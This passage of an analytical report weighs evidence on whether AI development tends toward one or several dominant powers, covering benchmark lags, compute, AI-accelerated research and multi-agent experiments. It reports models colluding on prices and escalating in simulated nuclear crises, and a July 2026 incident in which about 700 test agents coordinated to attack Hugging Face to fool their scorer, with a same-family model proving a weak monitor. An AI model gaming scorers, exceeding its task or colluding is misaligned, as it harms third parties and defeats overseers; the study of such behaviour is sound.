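This turnover suggests a multipolar scenario, since no developer kept a lasting lead over its rivals. But the count tracks models, so it includes cases where a company overtakes its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-holders, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro comes directly after its o3. Models also spend less time at the top when every developer improves faster, even if the developers are no closer together.

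The scores were also close. In mid-April 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155.1 and 157.7. The top score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so this 2.6-point gap equaled about ten weeks of progress. The gap was smaller than the uncertainty in any one of the scores.

All four companies are American. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. So the field looks multipolar among companies but much less so among countries.

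China has more contenders than the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Having so many makes it hard to eliminate China from the race by outdoing or disabling one firm, but it doesn't make any of those firms more likely to catch up with the leader. In the models of conflict, one close rival restrains a leader more than many distant ones do.

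### How far behind the followers are

Many of the closest followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI measured how far these models lag behind the overall leader. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leader was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

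The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leading model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled test scores. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested only cyber skills. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trail the leading closed models by four to seven months. One test had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. Another was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lag was longer on the network attack, where DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the leaders even when it was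 new.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more recent measurements, one of them for GLM-5.2's successor.

| What the test measured | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
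| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open-weight models | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Lags of this size suggest that a leader can't keep a capability to itself for long, which favours a multipolar outcome. But the true lag is probably larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

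The open-weight models also hadn't matched the biggest recent advances. AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models (CAISI). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the two institutes jointly tested a newer Chinese model, which beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the American models.

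The most recent reports suggest that Chinese models are falling further behind. Their lag could grow to as much as nine months, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. A recent change in the index's methods had set Chinese models back slightly.

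China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a very different picture in October, putting the performance gap at a record low of around 3%. Such percentages are hard to interpret. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports a similar gap of 2.7%, using ratings based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but cut the percentage gap to 1.6%. Most everyday questions also don't need a frontier model, so people may hardly notice a difference that matters a great deal in research or hacking.

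A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Weaker models can also be very cheap. In AISI's tests, one long run cost about $85 with a leading Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. Weaker models can help defenders as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

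### Chips, data centres and money

The leading AI developers differ much more in their resources than in their test scores. The American ones have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would make about $764 billion in capital investments in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese ones. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic (80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

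The American total is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts investment by the companies that run the largest data centres at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and if the trend continued, it would exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Few newcomers could afford to compete at the frontier at that rate of spending. But the money comes from several rival companies, so it is stronger evidence for one leading country than for one leading company.

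A large advantage in computing power produces only a short lead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates from past trends that 16 times the computing power should put the United States about 13 months ahead. That is four doublings, so each one adds a little over three months. If that relationship held, a two-year lead would require about 170 times the follower's computing power, and American developers could give up half of their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead.

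The actual lead is about half of those 13 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, because followers also read about techniques that have already worked and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price.

If this is right, the followers are close partly because the leaders have allowed it. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. Governments can also lengthen the lag. Chinese developers had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce has tightened the rules on this. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu,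 which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases as a result.

China could eventually supply its own chips, but they are currently much less powerful than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China would have to compensate with far more chips or better designs.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

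AI that accelerates its own development could turn a small lead into a large one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came to a stronger conclusion in an assessment published on 5 November, after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the past year as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the pace has risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How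 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, that means the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

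The main estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where models may improve faster than on other tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Outsiders also can't check much of the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster, which suggests it thinks they are worth copying.

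METR also concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default. This summary comes from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, without saying which. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this either.

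In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Some experts had expected a much smaller speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

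A doubled pace doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough for a lead to sustain itself, because AI assistants could raise the pace once and then add little more. Feedback also favours a single winner only if one developer gets much more of it than the others. If Anthropic moved at 1.9 times the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year while a rival stayed at 14, the gap between them would grow by almost 13 points a year, or nearly a year of the rival's progress. If the rival accelerated equally, it would remain the same number of months behind. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show which of these is happening.

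### Models that outsiders can't use

Published comparisons mostly cover publicly available models, and developers don't always release their best ones. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic. One had finished training in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October. Thezvi points out that the acceleration is clear only when these models are included. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

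Unreleased models make the followers look closer than they are. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, which would bring Epoch AI's seven-month average to about nine. There is some evidence that Chinese developers release their models more hastily, so they probably hold back less. The same problem affects comparisons between American companies. If one of them had a model six months ahead of every released model and used it only for its own research, the public rankings could still show a close race.

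Delaying the release of models can also lengthen the lead itself, since followers can't train on the answers of a model they can't access. According to ChinaTalk, if American developers withheld each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new training material, and the balance between them might hardly change.

The American government is not trying to merge the developers. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, and a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones. Competition with China, however, encourages the government to seek a larger national lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. When the researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead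 would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concludes from their policies that they want the largest lead possible. Government action so far therefore favours one dominant country with several independent companies.

### The same lag can mean a larger gap

Power depends on the difference in what the systems can do, which a lag in time doesn't measure directly. If the leader improves at a steady rate, the gap in points is the lag multiplied by that rate. The table uses two measured rates from Epoch AI and two faster ones for illustration. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering.

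| Pace of progress | ECI points a year | Gap from a four-month lag | Lag from an eight-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 2 points | 16 months |
| The frontier since September 2024 | 14 | 4.7 points | 6.9 months |
| 1.9 times the frontier's pace | 26.6 | 8.9 points | 3.6 months |
| Four times the frontier's pace | 56 | 18.7 points | 1.7 months |

Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap equals nearly seven months of progress. The four-month estimate is lower mainly because it treats an open-weight model as having caught up once it is roughly as good as a closed one. The six-month estimate uses a stricter standard and is much closer to seven months.

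A constant lag in months has already hidden a growing gap in capability once. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier began to advance about 90% faster in April 2024, so a developer that stayed exactly three months behind throughout would have seen its gap in points nearly double.

A shrinking lag can mislead in the same way. AISI's lag of four to seven months in cyber skills is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. But if the leaders were improving twice as fast by 2026, four to seven months would be as large a gap as eight to 14 months at the old pace. The followers' skills could then have fallen further behind even though the lag in months got shorter.

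Lags also leave out the leader's latest progress, because they measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis of the Artificial Analysis index by yaroslavvb (2026), gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

Nobody knows how to convert index points into power. If the useful work an AI can do keeps doubling, as in the earlier example of a 26-week lag, a developer with a four-month lead has an AI that can do 26% more work than its rival's if doubling takes a year, and 16 times as much if it takes a month.

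### Why a close race fits both views

Suppose two developers are two months apart, and the leader then automates enough research to progress four times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made eight months of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too, so the lag is still two months, but the gap in capability is four times as large. If both later reach 16 times the old pace, the gap grows to 32 months of ordinary progress. Every public ranking before the first speed-up would have shown the two developers close together.

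The same start can also end with several poles. If progress slows again at some level of capability, the follower reaches that level two months later and the gap closes. The follower may also be able to protect itself in the meantime. That depends on how long attack and defence take, which no benchmark measures.

A close race is only weak evidence that the world is heading for a multipolar outcome. Suppose a close race would be roughly 90% likely if the world were heading for a multipolar outcome and 80% likely if it were heading for a unipolar one. Someone who began by thinking the two outcomes equally likely should then raise the chance of a multipolar outcome only from 50% to 53%. Seventeen changes of lead are little more evidence than one, because they all come from the same period, before feedback was strong.

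It would be more informative to know whether the leading developer's research is accelerating faster than its rivals'. Finding out would require the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, but at several companies at once and with fewer redactions.

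## Experiments and incidents involving many AI agents

Researchers study how AI systems would treat each other by putting several language models into the same game, market or imaginary war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of such groups into three categories. In miscoordination, agents with the same goals fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that harm others.

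Conflict and collusion bear most directly on whether several AIs would restrain one another.

### Sharing a limited resource

Shared-resource games fall between miscoordination and conflict, because every agent wants the resource to last but also wants a large share of it. Suppose a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and the stock left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, which is less than the 60 tonnes they need for the third month's catch.

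GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), has five copies of one language model share a resource that collapses if they overuse it. Only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did much better when their members could talk.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that the agents may fail because they can't predict the long-term effects of how much they take. In support of this, groups in the original study lasted longer when the researchers told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Cooperation also sometimes collapsed, and inequality rose, when a newcomer that cared only about its own catch joined a cooperative group.

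These results come from two-year-old models, and newer ones may well do better. Each group consisted of copies of the same model, so GovSim doesn't show how models from rival developers would share a resource. Follow-up studies mostly examine institutions, as part of a wider research programme called cooperative AI. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) looks at agents that govern their own commons, and other researchers have tested elected leaders, punishment and reputation.

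### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of conflict between AI agents. In each simulation, copies of a single model controlled all the nations. Several of the models tended to escalate, even against copies of themselves. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

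*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which didn't have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a random accident replaced a side's choice with a more severe one, and only that side knew it was an accident. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

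Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Deterrence worked poorly in these games. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides treated each other as credible. While the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but it went further once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no deadline, and it lost all four such games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games. Rivals that had learned to expect restraint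 from it were unprepared.

The design of the games probably explains some of this aggression. Every game produced a winner, so a model in a losing position had little reason to settle for survival, and no real people died if it gambled. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from those without them in other ways. Three games between copies are too few to show whether a model is more peaceful towards a copy of itself than towards a rival.

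Payne also describes an earlier tournament he ran with Alloui-Cros, in which models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was catastrophic for them in hostile groups. If developers copied whichever models scored best, trusting models would disappear from such groups. Hendrycks similarly fears that competition will favour selfish AIs.

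### Sellers that keep prices high without an agreement

The best evidence on collusion comes from simulated markets, where colluding sellers harm customers. The sellers can't talk to each other, but each sees the others' past prices. In one market with four sellers, each earns 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 if all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05.

A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34 instead of 0.20. If the others then return to the competitive price, everyone earns 0.08 in each later period. The cheater gains 0.14 once but then loses 0.12 per period, so two periods of punishment leave it worse off. A patient seller that expects to be punished will therefore keep its price high, even though nobody has promised to. Because collusion at the expense of outsiders doesn't always need a binding agreement, it is a more immediate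 concern among AIs than it would otherwise be.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that language models can reach prices above the competitive level on their own. They had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agents to maximise long-run profit without mentioning collusion. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both, but were higher when the instructions simply repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

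To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about a price war was at least part of the cause. The main experiment used a model from 2023 and only two sellers, but the latest version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) found agents colluding in a different way, by dividing the market between them.

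Collusion becomes harder when sellers differ in certain ways. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one factor at a time, using agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
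| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Later punishment doesn't deter a short-sighted seller, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to punish. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A capability gap between two AIs may therefore not stop them from colluding.

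Collusion broke down in this experiment when there were five sellers, which fits the hope that AIs will find it harder to conspire when there are more of them. But the number of sellers needed to prevent collusion depends on the model. In a later experiment, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 charged about 44% more than the competitive price, compared with 11% for the four DeepSeek agents.

### Mixed groups compared with copies

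That later experiment, in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), is the most direct comparison of varied groups with groups of copies. It used one inexpensive model each from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee tested 11 combinations in the four-seller market, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. He measured collusion on a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

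| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

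A low score can result from overpricing as well as from competition. The GPT agents' prices usually drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 runs between copies of Gemini they stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned by competing. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it was miscoordination, since the agents were all seeking more profit and could have earned it by cutting prices together.

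Mixing different models didn't by itself reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and markets of copies of a single model averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude colluded more successfully together than either did with its own copies. The market with one of each model was much more competitive, but that result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

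The low score of the one-of-each market is also hard to attribute to variety, because that market included GPT. The three pairings of GPT with another model averaged 0.07, close to the 0.02 for one of each, while the three pairings without GPT averaged 0.66. A single model that never settles on a price may have broken up the collusion, and a fourth model with steadier prices in GPT's place might have left it intact.

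Gemini raised prices but didn't profit most from the increase. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Sellers that charged a few cents less than Gemini took some of its customers, and after the first 30 periods Gemini cut its price only about a fifth of the time when a rival newly undercut it. A more capable rival might notice this and take many more customers. The collusion may therefore depend partly on the sellers being too passive to exploit one another, which would make it a poor guide to how smarter systems would behave.

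Lee used the cheapest models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so stronger versions may behave differently. But he reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models from different companies colluded about as much as copies of the same model did. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not.

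Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted such software, but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion may require similar systems. Their own agents stayed close to competitive prices when they faced Q-learning, an older kind of algorithm that learns by trial and error. Differences in how systems work may therefore matter more than which company made them. Today's leading AI models are all language models, so having several developers doesn't necessarily provide that variety.

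### Assigned goals and short games

Researchers gave the agents their goals in all these experiments. A "patient" seller is a model whose instructions mention a long horizon, and a national leader is a model playing that role. Small changes in the instructions or the scenario changed the results a lot, as with the nuclear deadlines and the two versions of the pricing instructions. The experiments are therefore good evidence that current models can collude, bluff and escalate without anyone telling them to, but weaker evidence of how often models would do so elsewhere.

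A superintelligence with lasting interests of its own would have options that agents in a 300-period market lack. It might inspect a rival's code before trusting it, build machinery to enforce a treaty, or hide its strength for years.

Some findings depend more on incentives than on the particular model, so they are more likely to carry over to other models. For example, collusion is easier when cheating is visible and punishment is severe, whoever the sellers are. But incentives often allow several stable outcomes, and Trivedi and colleagues argue that details such as the timing and scale of deployment can determine which one a group reaches. Four copies of Gemini with identical instructions reached near-monopoly profits in 16 of 20 runs and got stuck at a ruinous price in the other four. Someone who knew everything about each AI separately might still be unable to predict what they would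 do together.

### When about 700 agents joined an attack

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without researchers arranging it. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible, and each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

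This was collusion in the sense Hammond and colleagues use. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the task but would give the group useful information. METR believes that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have achieved alone. They also duplicated work and sometimes had disputes, so they were far from perfectly unified, but they came closer to Yudkowsky's picture of many AIs acting as one than any agents in the laboratory games did.

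The large number of agents did not prevent the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The rest held back, but the attack went ahead without them. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had similar training and the same kind of task, so whatever made one willing to join probably made the others willing too.

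The incident is weak evidence about a world of several independent AI powers because these agents, like a million copies run by one company, were not separate poles. A more relevant test would have included agents from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer, with something to lose if the attack succeeded. Those agents might have resisted, raised the alarm or joined in.

Training may also explain why the agents were willing to help one another. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether this training caused the behaviour. If it did, a developer could change the behaviour through training, and the behaviour would not be evidence that AIs naturally side with one another.

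Independent organisations did provide some restraint. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. By then the attack was fading, because many of the agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped running a day earlier for reasons METR couldn't determine.

The investigation itself ran into the problem of similar AIs checking one another. METR's investigators had too much material to read in six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the model lied, but couldn't rule this out. Giving the same records to a model from another developer would be a simple way to test whether an independent AI is a better monitor.

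## Forecasts, and how perceived likelihood shapes preference

Nobody can run such experiments on superintelligent AIs, so people who plan for them have to rely on forecasts. Those forecasts may also affect what people want. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, unipolar scenarios are popular partly because they seem safer and partly because they seem more likely.

Likelihood is a good reason to work on a scenario. Someone with limited time should usually spend more of it on futures that may happen, even if they hope for a different one. But being likely doesn't make an outcome better. Expectations can also change the odds by changing what people do. For example, a company that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to race.

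People who think an outcome is both more likely and better aren't necessarily biased, because the same reason can support both views. For example, if attacking is much easier than defending, one power will probably defeat the rest, and a world of several powers would be dangerous for as long as it lasted. Someone who believes attacking is much easier has a sound reason both to expect a unipolar outcome and to prefer it.

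### Liking what seems likely

Psychologists call the mistaken version anticipatory rationalisation. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested for it in the week before the 2000 US presidential election (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002). They gave each of 288 people in and around San Francisco one of several forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be.

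Republicans and Democrats tended to rate a candidate more highly when the forecast favoured him, even if he belonged to the other party. The effect was weakest among Democrats rating Bush, where it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Nonpartisans showed no such trend, perhaps because they cared less who won.

People who read the election forecast also learned how many voters supported each candidate, which might have swayed them by itself. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second study about tuition fees, which university trustees would decide. They told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or very small rise or fall in fees. The students rated large changes as more desirable when the stated chance was higher, whether fees were going up or down. The stated chance made no difference to their ratings of small changes.

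These effects were modest. The published test statistics imply that the forecast explained about 4% of the variation in ratings of Bush and 6% for Gore, once the other factors in the analysis are set aside (partial eta squared). Party explained about 40%. In the tuition study, students much preferred lower fees whatever the odds. A forecast can make an unwelcome outcome seem less bad, but these studies give no reason to think it usually reverses a preference.

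Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) examined how people's views of an expected outcome change when it arrives. In her small first study, the 50 San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than the 29 surveyed just before.

In her second study, 248 smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking took place where a new law would soon forbid it. After the law took effect, 121 of them answered again and reported having smoked less in those places than they had first said. The other 127 answered again just before it took effect, and their estimates didn't change.

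Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. They were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about his presidency as more negative (Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*). Even people who had wanted another candidate tended to warm to him. Laurin explains that people rationalise what they feel stuck with, and that an outcome feels more real once it arrives (Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*). The effect varies by issue. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, but its decision on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less (Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*).

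### Believing what one wants

Wishful thinking works in the other direction, from preference to forecast. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 people whom they wanted to win the 2016 US presidential election and whom they expected to win, then showed them new evidence. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected.

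Knowing the facts reduces wishful thinking but does not remove it. Citizens' predictions about Germany's next coalition converged once they knew the result of the 2021 federal election, but supporters of different parties still expected significantly different governments.

Wishful thinking and rationalisation produce the same pattern, in which people think that likely outcomes are good and good outcomes are likely. Kay and colleagues cite earlier studies that found average correlations between perceived likelihood and desirability of 0.54 for 39 possible future events and 0.51 for the 1980 US election. To find out which judgement came first, researchers have to change one in an experiment and measure the other, because a correlation can't show the order.

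### From voters to AI strategists

None of these studies involved people who plan for advanced AI, so applying the findings to them is an inference. Kay and colleagues found rationalisation only among people who cared a great deal about the outcome, as AI strategists do, which supports the inference. But strategists have often spent years arguing about the question with colleagues, unlike voters giving quick ratings at an airport, so the findings may not apply to them.

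Laurin's main finding applies less well to AI because it concerns outcomes that have already happened, and superintelligence doesn't exist yet. People already live with competition among several AI companies, so if this effect influences AI strategists at all, it should make them view a multipolar world more favorably.

Some people react in the opposite way, valuing an option more when it becomes less available, a tendency Kay and colleagues discuss as reactance. A strategist who keeps hearing that a unipolar outcome is inevitable may work harder for a multipolar one. People who expect one misaligned AI to kill everyone have not come to like that outcome. Rationalisation probably affects them less directly, if at all, for instance by making a benevolent singleton seem more attractive than it would if they thought a multipolar outcome was achievable.

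To settle some of this, researchers could tell half of a group of AI strategists that a respected forecast puts the chance of a unipolar outcome at 30%, and tell the other half 70%. Both halves would rate the same descriptions of a unipolar and a multipolar world. If the forecast explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, as in the studies by Kay and colleagues, the experiment would need about 150 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The descriptions would have to specify how easy attack and defence were, because participants might otherwise infer this from the forecast and have a good reason to change their ratings.

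### Expecting a winner can help to create one

In the racing models, developers who think second place is intolerable take more risks. Their belief may also make a single winner more likely, depending on who holds it.

A leader that expects one winner will keep its discoveries secret, and its government may merge projects or restrict exports, all of which tends to lengthen the followers' lag. But followers that also expect one winner will spend more, copy faster and perhaps steal, which tends to shorten it. Even a follower that knows it can't win has a reason to keep racing, because staying close leaves the leader less time to gain a decisive advantage. The expectation of a single winner can therefore be partly self-defeating.

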